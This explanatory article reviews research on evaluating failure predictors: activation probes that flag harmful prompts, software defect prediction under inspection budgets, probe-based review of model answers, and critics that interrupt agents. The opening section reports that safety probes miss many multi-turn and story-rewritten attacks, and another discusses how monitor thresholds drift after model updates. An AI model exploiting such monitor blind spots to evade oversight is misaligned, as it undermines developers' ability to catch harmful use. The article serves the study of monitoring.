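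Neither repair solved the other problems. The probe with ten-token windows missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts directly, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but they don't present the probes as a complete defence.

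### A new model version

Developers often update a model without changing its purpose. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes on the new activations. The probes classified prompts, for example as harmful or as containing private information. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as large.

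Fine-tuning caused a large drop in probe performance in 43% to 54% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% for quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there, but encoded slightly differently.

Some probes were much more fragile than others. Large drops occurred in 57% of the tests of privacy probes but only 8% of the tests of probes trained on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. That ranking may not be reliable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used XSTest, and reports that probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after fine-tuning. Quantization alone caused no comparable drop, which agrees with Duan.

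Duan's preferred repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models, learns to convert the new model's activations into the old model's, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. This repaired all 111 damaged probes on which Duan tried it, but the standard was fairly lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC.

A probe's false-alarm rate can also change sharply while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1% of harmless ones, then updated the models without changing the thresholds. In 18 comparisons using public versions of models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUROC changed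 by more than 0.0058.

This can happen when an update raises the scores of harmless and harmful prompts together. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.3 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only one standard deviation above the new mean, so about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the prompts does not change. For a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 150,000 a day.

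To repair the probe, the developer keeps a collection of harmless prompts, scores them with the updated model and moves the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. Resetting the threshold brought the average false-alarm rate to within 4% of its target in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the outcome. Converting the activations, as Duan recommends, preserved the AUROC but was not enough by itself. With one of the two conversion methods Shire and Kim tried, the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

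The developer can't tell from harmless prompts whether the probe still catches harmful ones. That requires labelled harmful prompts, which can be scored again after each update. Correctness probes are harder to check because an updated model gets different questions wrong, so the developer has to run the new model on the test questions and grade its answers again before measuring recall. Even a completely new probe may not perform as well as the old one. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes for several versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and the AUROC on MATH was 0.84 for the version trained to follow instructions but 0.74 for the one trained to reason at length.

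## Ranking code by defects found per unit of inspection effort

A predictor can rank failures well and still be a poor guide to inspection if the cases with the highest scores take the longest to check. This often happens with software, because long files tend to have more defects and take longer to read.

Suppose a program has one file of 1,000 lines with three defects, and ten files of 100 lines. Four of the short files have one defect each, and the other six have none. A team that measures effort by the number of files inspected would start with the long file, because it has three defects and a short file has 0.4 on average. But the ten short files together take about as long to read as the long one, and reading them finds four defects.

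### Recall at 20% of effort, and Popt

Researchers usually measure the effort of inspecting a file by its lines of code, and the effort of inspecting a code change by the number of lines it adds and deletes. Recall at 20% of effort is the share of all defects, or of all defective modules, that a team finds if it follows the predictor's ranking and stops after 20% of the lines. The 20% cutoff comes from earlier findings that about 20% of the files contain about 80% of the defects.

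Another measure, Popt, covers every budget. Plot the share of defects found against the share of lines inspected, and let S be the area under that curve. Then:

Popt = 1 − (S(optimal) − S(predictor)) / (S(optimal) − S(worst))

The optimal order starts with the modules that have the most defects per line, and the worst order is the reverse. Popt is therefore 1 for the best possible order, 0 for the worst, and 0.5 on average for a random one. In the example, 20% of the effort is 400 lines. If the defects in the long file are evenly spaced, three possible orders score as follows:

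| Inspection order | Defects found in 400 lines | Popt |
|---|---|---|
| Long file, then short files at random | 17% | 0.43 |
| Short files at random, then long file | 23% | 0.57 |
| Four defective short files, then long file, then the rest | 57% | 1.00 |

A team could move from the first row to the second just by sorting the files by length.

Many predictors output the probability that a module is defective, which is usually highest for long modules. Dividing that probability by the number of lines gives a better ranking when a team can inspect only a limited amount of code. *On effort-aware metrics for defect prediction* (Çarka, Esposito and Falessi, 2022) illustrates this with seven files, three of them defective, and a team that can inspect 358 lines. The team finishes two files and finds one defective file if it inspects them in order of probability, but finishes three and finds two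 if it uses probability per line. In the paper's tests of ten classifiers on 14 projects, the best classifier under one ranking was usually not the best under the other.

Both measures can favour short modules too much if the labels record only whether a module is defective. The long file in the example then counts as one defect, although it has three. As a result, the short files appear to have four times as many defects per line as the long one, when they have only a third more.

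### Risky changes are large

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013) applied effort-aware evaluation to code changes. They collected more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects and measured 14 properties of each, such as the number of files it touched and its author's experience.

Their logistic regression looked useful on the usual measures, with an average recall of 64% and a precision of 34%. They calculated that, for an open-source project with 9.4 changes a day, it would flag 3.4 changes, of which 1.3 would be defective.

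They then ranked the changes by predicted probability and stopped after 20% of the changed lines. Recall was 5% on the open-source projects and 8% on the commercial ones, whereas a random order would have found 20%. Large changes are more likely to contain a defect, so in a ranking by probability, a few very large changes take up most of the 20%.

To correct this, Kamei and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict defects per changed line. Its target was 0 for a sound change and 1 divided by the number of changed lines for a defective one. Recall at 20% of effort rose to 28% on the open-source projects and 43% on the commercial ones, or 35% overall. The result became well known, but the average Popt on the open-source projects was 0.55, barely better than random, and on Mozilla the regression did worse than a random order at every budget they tried. The study also used cross-validation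 instead of a time-ordered test.

### Twelve rules without training

In *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, Yang and colleagues (2016) asked whether ranking code changes requires training on past defects. They tested 12 rules that each ranked changes by a single metric, lowest value first. One of the best rules started with changes to the shortest files. A team can apply such a rule to a new project immediately because it requires no record of past defects.

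The comparison used the six open-source projects from the 2013 study. In the time-ordered test, the regression learned from two months of changes, skipped the next two months and then ranked the changes from the two months after that. The shortest-files rule found 43% of defective changes with 20% of the effort, while the regression found 31%. The rule's average Popt was 0.71, compared with 0.58 for the regression. The better results from a rule that sorts by one number suggest that much of the research on defect prediction had made a simple problem too complicated.

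Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers but drew the opposite conclusion. When they looked at each project separately, about half of the 12 rules had lower recall than the best trained predictor. A team with no defect labels can't tell in advance which rules to avoid. Fu and Menzies therefore built OneWay, which tries all 12 rules on past changes with known labels and applies the best one to new changes.

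The table shows results at 20% of inspection effort. Each figure is the median over many test periods, and the base rate is for the whole project.

| Project | Base rate | Recall, regression | Recall, shortest files first | Recall, OneWay | Precision, random forest | Precision, OneWay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugzilla | 36% | 30% | 45% | 36% | 59% | 39% |
| Eclipse Platform | 14% | 30% | 43% | 41% | 38% | 11% |
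| Mozilla | 5% | 18% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 4% |
| Eclipse JDT | 14% | 34% | 45% | 42% | 31% | 12% |
| Columba | 31% | 42% | 44% | 56% | 50% | 25% |
| PostgreSQL | 25% | 36% | 43% | 44% | 69% | 23% |
| Average | | 32% | 43% | 42% | 46% | 19% |

These results refute the 2016 study less thoroughly than Fu and Menzies suggest. Yang and colleagues claimed only that many simple rules did better, and the shortest-files rule had higher recall than the regression on all six projects. OneWay, which uses the labels only to choose a rule, did about as well as that rule on average. The stronger part of Fu and Menzies's objection is that the shortest-files rule stood out only once the results on these six projects were known, so a team with a seventh project can't be sure that it will be the best rule there too.

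The last two columns matter more to the dispute. Among the changes it inspected, the random forest was right more than twice as often as OneWay. On five of the six projects, OneWay's precision was even slightly below the base rate, so a reviewer who picked changes at random would have found defects about as often per change. OneWay can still have high recall because of how the quantities are related:

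recall = share of changes inspected × precision / base rate

Ranking short changes first lets reviewers inspect more changes within the same number of lines. Recall therefore rises, even if the ranking is no better than chance at telling defective changes from sound ones. The gain is real if inspection effort depends only on the number of lines read.

### The number of changes to inspect

Huang, Xia and Lo (2017), in *Supervised vs unsupervised models*, argued that inspection takes effort beyond reading lines. They objected that the shortest-files rule requires developers to inspect many more changes, ranks many false alarms near the top, and does not beat the regression on F1.

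The longer version of their study, *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (2018), reports that in the time-ordered test, covering 20% of the lines in a two-month period meant inspecting an average of 223 changes with the regression and 516 with the rule. That is roughly five changes per working day compared with 12. The rule raised recall by about two fifths but more than doubled the number of changes to inspect.

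The difference was larger when they trained the regression on five of the projects and ranked every change in the sixth. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Project | All changes | Inspected, regression | Inspected, shortest files first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugzilla | 4,620 | 1,712 (37%) | 2,359 (51%) |
| Columba | 4,455 | 1,687 (38%) | 3,605 (81%) |
| Eclipse JDT | 35,386 | 2,370 (7%) | 26,062 (74%) |
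| Eclipse Platform | 64,250 | 17,562 (27%) | 40,748 (63%) |
| Mozilla | 98,275 | 19,584 (20%) | 56,578 (58%) |
| PostgreSQL | 20,431 | 3,147 (15%) | 15,105 (74%) |

When effort is measured in lines changed, 20% of the effort can cover most of the changes in a project, because a few changes are enormous. The largest one in Columba accounts for about 13% of all the lines changed in that project's history. Other changes only rename a file and modify no lines, so they count as taking no effort to inspect.

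In practice, a reviewer has to work out what each change is for before judging it, and may have to ask someone who knows that part of the code. In the invented example, the long file takes five hours to read at 200 lines an hour, and so do the ten short files together. If a reviewer also needs half an hour to get oriented in each file, the long file takes 5.5 hours, or 1.8 hours per defect, and the short files take ten hours, or 2.5 hours per defect. The long file becomes the better choice once orientation takes more than about 12 minutes per file.

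Huang and colleagues also counted initial false alarms, the sound changes a reviewer inspects before reaching the first defective one. Earlier research on debugging tools had found that developers stop following a tool's suggestions if the first few don't help. If each change at the top of a ranking has a 5% chance of being defective, a reviewer will inspect an average of 19 sound changes before finding a defect. With a 30% chance, the average is between two and three. Reviewers could therefore abandon a ranking before finding a defect, even if it has excellent recall at 20% of effort.

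Their own method trains a logistic regression to identify the changes that are probably defective, then ranks those by probability per changed line, which favors small changes. It turns to the remaining changes only if some of the budget is left. Its recall was about as high as that of the shortest-files rule and 47% to 108% higher than that of the 2013 regression, depending on the test. It required inspecting about as many changes as the 2013 regression and produced about as many initial false alarms. The labels were therefore useful, mainly for excluding small changes that were unlikely to be defective.

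None of these measures accounts for the order in which work arrives. Bludau and Pretschner argue in *Rethinking Effort Awareness* that effort-aware evaluations neglect time and therefore overstate how well predictors of defective changes perform. A team could rank two months of changes only after the two months were over, but a reviewer who wants to catch a defect before release has to decide whether to inspect each change before later ones exist.

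### Ranking whole files by size

A similar dispute took place over cross-project prediction. In 2018, Yuming Zhou and colleagues compared published methods with two rules that use only the length of a module. ManualDown ranks the longest modules first, and ManualUp ranks the shortest first. The rules performed as well as or better than most of the trained methods. Zhou and colleagues recommended ManualDown as the baseline for performance measures that ignore inspection effort, and ManualUp for those that account for it.

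Two opposite rules are needed because the results depend heavily on the measure. In the invented example, ManualDown starts with the long file and ManualUp with the short ones. Each rule scores well on the measure that suits it, although both rank files by length alone.

Ni, Xia and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Revisiting Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Effort-Aware Cross-Project Defect Prediction* that the 2018 study had copied the trained methods' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods. Those papers used different set-ups and reported different measures. Ni and colleagues therefore ran four of the best methods from Herbold's benchmark under the same conditions as the two rules.

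ManualDown still beat the trained methods in most cases on measures that ignore effort, but it did so by requiring more inspection and raising more false alarms. On effort-aware measures, neither ManualUp nor the trained methods won consistently. Ni and colleagues then introduced EASC, which classifies modules with naive Bayes and ranks each group by defect probability per line, much as Huang and colleagues had done for changes. Across 82 projects and 11 measures, EASC was usually at least as good as ManualDown on measures that ignore effort and far better than ManualUp on effort-aware measures.

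Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting 'revisiting supervised methods for effort-aware cross-project defect prediction'*, found a flaw in this comparison. EASC ranked modules by defect probability per line of code, while the four older methods ranked them by defect probability alone. EASC could have scored higher on effort-aware measures just because it divided by length, even if its probabilities were no better.

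One study applied the same ranking formulas to every method on 11 datasets. Ranking by probability alone had very poor recall at 20% of inspection effort. Dividing the probability by module length without first separating the modules meant inspecting too many modules and produced too many initial false alarms. Separating the modules before dividing by length worked best overall. Once all the methods used that formula, almost none of the techniques for selecting similar training modules helped. Two techniques that adjust the training data to resemble the target project did help, finding about 15% more defective modules.

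Li and colleagues also varied the threshold for calling a module probably defective. As they raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, precision generally increased, while recall, the number of modules to inspect and the number of initial false alarms fell. A team can therefore adjust the threshold to suit its reviewers, but can't improve all four measures at once.

Trained predictors have not clearly outperformed untrained ones. Liu and colleagues argue that many reported improvements come from comparing predictors that flag different amounts of code. A predictor that flags twice as many lines as another should find more defects even if its ranking is no better. When they gave each predictor the same inspection budget, most of the recent ones they tested did no better than a simple untrained baseline.

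### When a predictor saves money

All these measures leave out the cost of a missed defect. Herbold (2019), in *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction*, includes that cost and works out when using a predictor costs less than both inspecting everything and inspecting nothing.

In the simplest version, inspecting a module costs one unit, and a defect that reaches users costs C units. Inspection isn't perfect, so it misses the defect in a defective module with probability m. The total cost has three parts:

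cost = flagged modules + C × defective modules not flagged + C × m × defective modules flagged

Inspecting nothing means paying C for every defective module. Inspecting everything means paying one unit for every module, plus C for each defect that inspection misses. The predictor is cheaper than both if:

flagged / (defective flagged × (1 − m)) < C < unflagged / (defective unflagged × (1 − m))

In terms of precision and residual risk, the condition is:

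1 / (precision × (1 − m)) < C < 1 / (residual risk × (1 − m))

For naive Bayes on the NASA dataset PC2, C has to be between 47 and 799 if inspection never misses a defect, and between 67 and 1,141 if it misses 30% of them. Both limits rise when inspection misses more defects, because preventing each defect then takes more work.

The formula also shows why no single precision or recall threshold can define success. A precision of 10% is enough if a defect costs 20 times as much as an inspection and reviewers find every defect in the modules they inspect. In that case, a precision of 75%, a criterion in the 2009 cross-project study, would be far stricter than necessary. But a predictor that meets that criterion could still lose money if the modules it doesn't flag contain so many costly defects that the team should inspect everything.

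Herbold also gives a version in which inspection cost depends on code length. In the invented example, let C be the cost of a defect, measured in lines of reading, and assume that inspection finds every defect.

| Files the team inspects | Lines read per defect found | Unread lines per defect missed | C for which this is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long file | 333 | 250 | None |
| The ten short files | 250 | 333 | 250 to 333 |
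| The four defective short files | 100 | 533 | 100 to 533 |

Inspecting only the long file is never the cheapest option. If a defect costs enough to justify reading 333 lines to find it, reading the short files is also justified, because the team finds a defect there every 250 lines. Sorting by length makes the predictor worthwhile only for a narrow range of defect costs. A predictor that identified the four defective short files would be worthwhile over a much wider range.

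The cost of setting up and running the predictor can narrow the range in practice by raising the lower limit and reducing the upper one. The range can also narrow because one defect can affect several files. In Herbold's 15 projects, the average number of files per defect ranged from 1.0 to 5.1. The cost model counts a defect as predicted only if the predictor flags every affected file. If it flags each one with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, it catches 49% of defects that affect two files and 17% of those that affect five. This requirement may be too strict, since an engineer who finds a problem in one file will often follow it into the next. But treating every file as a separate defect, as most studies do, makes the cost estimates inaccurate.

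### Use at Google and Meta

Teams at Avaya, BlackBerry and Cisco have adopted defect predictions for code changes, according to *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models* by Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues. A trial at Google is more informative because the researchers also checked what developers did with the predictions.

Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) describe a trial at Google in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* Their predictor scored each file by its past bug fixes and gave more weight to recent ones. When a developer submitted a change to one of the highest-scoring files, the code review tool displayed a warning that the file was prone to bugs. The researchers compared reviews from before and after the warnings were introduced and found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour.

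The warnings gave developers little to act on. Developers who worked on a troublesome file often already knew its history, and the warning did not identify a particular line or a remedy. Fixing another bug in the file would even raise its score, because the score was calculated from bug fixes.

Tests on past data could not have revealed this problem, because recall, precision and Popt are all calculated as if somebody inspects the flagged code and finds the defects in it. If developers review a flagged file just as they would have without the flag, the flag prevents no additional defects. In Herbold's model, m is then close to 1 for the extra inspection, so the lower limit on C is very large, however accurate the predictor is.

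*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes predictors that estimate how likely a code change is to cause a severe incident for users, so that Meta can hold back the riskiest changes at sensitive times, such as weekends. With logistic regression, holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of the incidents in the study's data, compared with 27.9% for the riskiest 10% and 84.6% for the riskiest half. A language model fine-tuned for the task did better than the regression.

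These figures count changes rather than lines. The riskiest changes are probably long, so reviewing 10% of changes could take far more than 10% of the reviewers' time. The figures would therefore mislead a team that had to read every flagged change. But when Meta holds a change back, much of the burden is the delay, which is no worse for a long change than for a short one, so the share of changes held back is a reasonable measure of the burden for this use.

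## Reviewing model answers under a fixed budget

When a model answers thousands of questions a day, a team can usually check only a small share of the answers before users see them. If every answer takes about the same time to check, the team doesn't need the effort-aware measures used for code. It can set its budget as a share of answers, say 5%, and count how many of the wrong answers are in the 5% selected by a score. Gulati and Wunder (2026) did this in *Auditing the Judge* for two scores from the same computation.

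### Two scores from one judging pass

The experiments used three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Each model wrote a solution to a problem, then received a second prompt that contained the solution and asked whether it was correct.

The first score, called the yes score, is the probability the model assigns to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It needs no training, and a team can calculate it for any model whose token probabilities are available.

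The second score comes from a probe on the last token of the judging prompt, just before the model gives its verdict. Gulati and Wunder built it in four steps:

1. Record the output of every attention head at that token. An attention head is a part of the model that brings in information from earlier tokens.
2. Measure how well each head separates right answers from wrong ones in the training data, and keep the best 32.
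3. Join their outputs into one list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, and train a small neural network to predict from it whether the answer is right.
4. Train the network five times from different random starting points and average the scores.

They used the same settings for all six combinations of model and dataset, so they couldn't pick the best settings for each test. They also left out answers that hit the length limit, which removed 11% of Llama's test answers on MATH.

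### How many errors remain

Residual risk, the error rate among answers released without review, follows from counting. The number of wrong answers left after the review is the total number of answers × error rate × (1 − recall). The number of answers released without review is the total × (1 − share reviewed). Dividing one by the other gives:

residual risk = error rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share reviewed)

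Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a team reviews the 50 with the worst scores. If these include 30 of the wrong answers, 70 remain among the 950 unreviewed ones, so the residual risk is 7.4%. If the team had picked 50 answers at random, it would have caught about five wrong ones and the residual risk would still be 10%.

The budget also limits how much any score can reduce risk. Fifty reviews can catch at most 50 wrong answers, leaving a residual risk of at least 5.3%. To bring it below 2%, the team would have to review at least 82 answers, even with a perfect ranking.

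For a given set of answers and a given budget, recall determines residual risk, so a study that reports an improvement in both has found only one improvement.

### What AUROC averages

Gulati and Wunder also prove a formula that connects AUROC to review budgets. If recall is averaged over every budget from 0% to 100%, then:

average recall = error rate / 2 + (1 − error rate) × AUROC

Average recall across budgets depends on how high the wrong answers rank on average, and so does AUROC. A wrong answer near the top of the ranking is caught at almost every budget, while one near the bottom is caught only at the largest budgets. Average recall gives a budget of 80% the same weight as a budget of 5%, although few teams could review 80% of their answers.

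Two scores can therefore have the same AUROC and very different recall at 5%. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose score A puts 40 of the 100 wrong answers in the top 50 and scatters the other 60 evenly through the rest. Score B scatters all 100 evenly through the top 650. Both have an AUROC of 0.69. With 50 reviews, the team catches 40 wrong answers using A and about eight using B. With 650 reviews, B is better, because the team catches all 100 using B and about 78 using A.

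### Results at 5% review

The probe caught more errors than the yes score in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The highest possible recall and the residual risks in this table are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and dataset | Error rate | Highest possible recall | Recall, probe | Recall, yes score | Residual risk, probe | Residual risk, yes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
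| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 83% | 48.8% | 26.3% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 40.2% | 30.8% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 22.7% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 25.4% | 20.0% | 14.4% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 46.8% | 47.9% |

Two scores with similar AUROCs can differ in how many errors they catch under a fixed budget, as happened with Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. The yes score had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe had 0.858, a gap within the margin of error. With 66 reviews, the probe caught 43 of the 107 errors and the yes score caught 33.

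The gains on MATH are small partly because a 5% review budget can do little there. Nearly every Llama answer that the probe selected was wrong, so a better ranking could hardly have found more errors at this budget, but 47% of the unreviewed answers were also wrong. A better probe would not help this team, which needs a bigger budget or a better model.

The probe's advantage also depends on the budget. On GSM8K, it disappeared for Gemma and Qwen2.5 once 20% of answers were reviewed. A team that can review that many answers could use the yes score instead and avoid grading answers to train a probe. Gulati and Wunder used roughly 7,000 graded answers for each one.

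Those labels make the comparison somewhat unfair, since the yes score had no training at all. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, included a fairer baseline in a study of questions about company filings. It was a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, but using only the model's token probabilities and its own true-or-false verdict on the answer. At 20% review, the three methods caught these shares of all errors:

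| Model | Probe | Trained classifier without activations | Verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 38% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 38% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 38% | 36% |

For Gemma, about half of the probe's advantage over the verdict came from having training labels. For Llama, the probe had no advantage over the trained classifier. The activations helped most with errors that the model repeated in all eight further attempts at the question. On Qwen3-8B, the probe caught 40% of these and the trained classifier 25%. A reviewer would otherwise have little reason to suspect such answers. But Qwen3-8B got 30% of the questions wrong, so even with the probe, about 21% of the unreviewed answers would be wrong.

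What the probes detect is less clear. A model usually judges its right answers to be correct and some of its wrong ones to be incorrect, so a probe trained on correctness may learn the model's judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with answers where the model's judgement was mistaken. Simple probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones often scored wrong answers that the model judged correct higher than right answers that it judged incorrect.

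Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that their probe could have the same problem. Its advantage over the yes score doesn't rule this out, because the activations may just measure the same confidence more precisely. If so, the probe will be weakest on the errors where the model is most confident. Wang's results on repeated errors are some evidence against this, although repeating an answer is not quite the same as endorsing it.

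### Three changes at once

Gulati and Wunder also trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other. In all six cases, the AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset. The last column shows the results of a classifier that used only seven features of the solution's text, such as its length and the number of digits.

| Model and test set | Probe, same dataset | Probe, other dataset | Yes score | Text features, other dataset |
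|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.822 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.873 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.848 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.696 | 0.771 |

The yes score beat the transferred probe in five of the six cases, so it is the safer choice for a team with no labels for its new task.

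The weight precision and token limit changed along with the dataset. The models used 16-bit weights and could write up to 2,048 tokens for GSM8K, but used 8-bit weights and could write up to 4,096 for MATH. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes. In Wang's study, precision and the token limit stayed the same, but moving a probe between two sets of financial questions still reduced its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. A new dataset can therefore cause a drop of this size without the other changes.

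One precaution may have made transfer worse. Gulati and Wunder trained a second version of the probe after removing whatever a linear function of the seven text features could explain, much as Di Cicco did for prompt length. This reduced performance only slightly on the original dataset. For Llama, the AUROC on MATH fell from 0.865 to 0.853. But when they trained the adjusted probe on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, its AUROC was 0.448, worse than chance. One possible cause, which their experiment doesn't prove, is that longer solutions change the activations differently in the two datasets, so a correction learned on one adds error on the other.

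### Errors that more computation can repair

A team can have the model try again instead of paying a reviewer. Gulati and Wunder had two models answer GSM8K problems five more times and took the most common answer. For Llama, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%, correcting 120 wrong answers but replacing 28 right answers with wrong ones. For Gemma, it corrected 19 answers and made seven right ones wrong.

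They then gave the extra attempts to only 10% of the problems. The table shows the gain in accuracy from choosing those problems with the probe.

| Model | Compared with a random choice | Compared with the yes score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.20 points | 1.22 points |
| Gemma 3 | 0.89 points | 0.00 points |

Both scores were useful, but the probe was better than the yes score only for Llama, where the yes score predicted errors poorly. For both models, choosing by the seven text features alone gave more than half of the probe's gain over a random choice.

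A perfect error detector would not be a perfect guide here, because an answer can be wrong and stay wrong. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with the same probability, independently of the others, and all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. The majority of five attempts then does this:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the majority is right | Change |
|---|---|---|
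| 10% | 1% | −9 points |
| 40% | 32% | −8 points |
| 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| 75% | 90% | +15 points |
| 90% | 99% | +9 points |

A team that starts with the answers most likely to be wrong would start with the first row, where voting does harm. In practice, wrong attempts often give different answers, so voting can help on harder problems than this. If the team can check whether an answer is right, for example by running tests on code, one right attempt is enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) shows that even then, the hardest problems do not benefit most from another attempt. A second attempt adds most where the chance of success is 1/2, and a third attempt adds most where it is 1/3.

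*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 of 720 answers to review, when half of the 720 were wrong. One ranked answers by risk alone, and the other also considered how easily a reviewer could correct the likely error. Both caught almost the same number of wrong answers, about 142 and 144. But reviewers could correct only about 43 of the errors from the available evidence when answers were ranked by risk alone, compared with about 102 with the other method.

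The researchers, from the company Tynapse, planted the errors themselves and decided which types were correctable. They counted a wrong figure as correctable if the source contained the right one, but they counted wrong conclusions as uncorrectable. The test design therefore favored the second ranking. That ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. A reviewer who can't correct a dangerous answer can still withhold it, so a team that cares mainly about harm should be wary of choosing answers for review because they are easy to fix.

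### Interrupting runs that would have succeeded

Acting on a prediction that an agent will fail can do more harm than ignoring it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a small language model, the critic, that predicted whether an agent's next action would lead to failure. The critic's AUROC on recorded data was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either rolled the agent back or added a warning to its context.

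On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the success rate of the agent model MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38% with rollbacks. In every HotPotQA case where an intervention turned a success into a failure, the agent would have answered correctly almost at once. For example, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. After the critic interrupted it, the agent began a search that triggered another alarm, and it reached its limit after 18 steps without answering.

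Whether interventions help on balance depends on two rates. Let r be the share of failing runs that they rescue and d the share of successful runs that they ruin. Then:

change in success rate = failure rate × r − (1 − failure rate) × d

Interventions help only if the failure rate is above d / (r + d). In the table, r and d combine results from HotPotQA and GAIA, a harder benchmark.

| Agent model | r | d | Break-even failure rate | Failure rate on HotPotQA | Change in success rate on HotPotQA |
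|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 37% | 30% | 0 to −4 points |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% | 43% | −2 to −7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 75% | 36% | −26 to −29 points |

A better critic would have helped only a little. On Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% with no interruptions, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate as the critic's. Even if the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success rates would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Finishing two runs and always choosing the better one would have added 7 to 11 points, but that requires a reliable way to choose.

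The researchers recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, with and without interventions, to estimate r and d before deployment. A pilot of this size should reveal severe harm but can't measure small benefits. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, about 32 of the 50 tasks would succeed without interventions, and intervening would cause about 11 of those to fail. Interventions would rescue about two of the other 18, which is compatible with a true rescue rate anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

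The choice of tasks for the pilot also matters. On GAIA, Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of the time and GLM-4.7 failed 66% of the time, both well above the break-even rates in the table. The formula predicts that interventions would help at these failure rates, but all four types lowered success rates on both models. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so chance may explain some of this. More likely, r and d differ between benchmarks, so an average over two benchmarks can mislead. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks where Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the time, the best type of intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

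Some errors need no intervention. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents using websites and desktop programs corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors studied without help. An alarm about an error the agent would correct itself would be accurate, but interrupting the agent could still be a mistake.

A team could instead train a predictor on the effect of the intervention. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, collected such data by copying ALFWorld runs at a given point and continuing each one twice, with and without a fresh look at the surroundings. When the agent's information was out of date, 17 of 106 runs succeeded only with the fresh look and ten succeeded only without it. When the information was correct, two runs succeeded only with the fresh look and six only without it.

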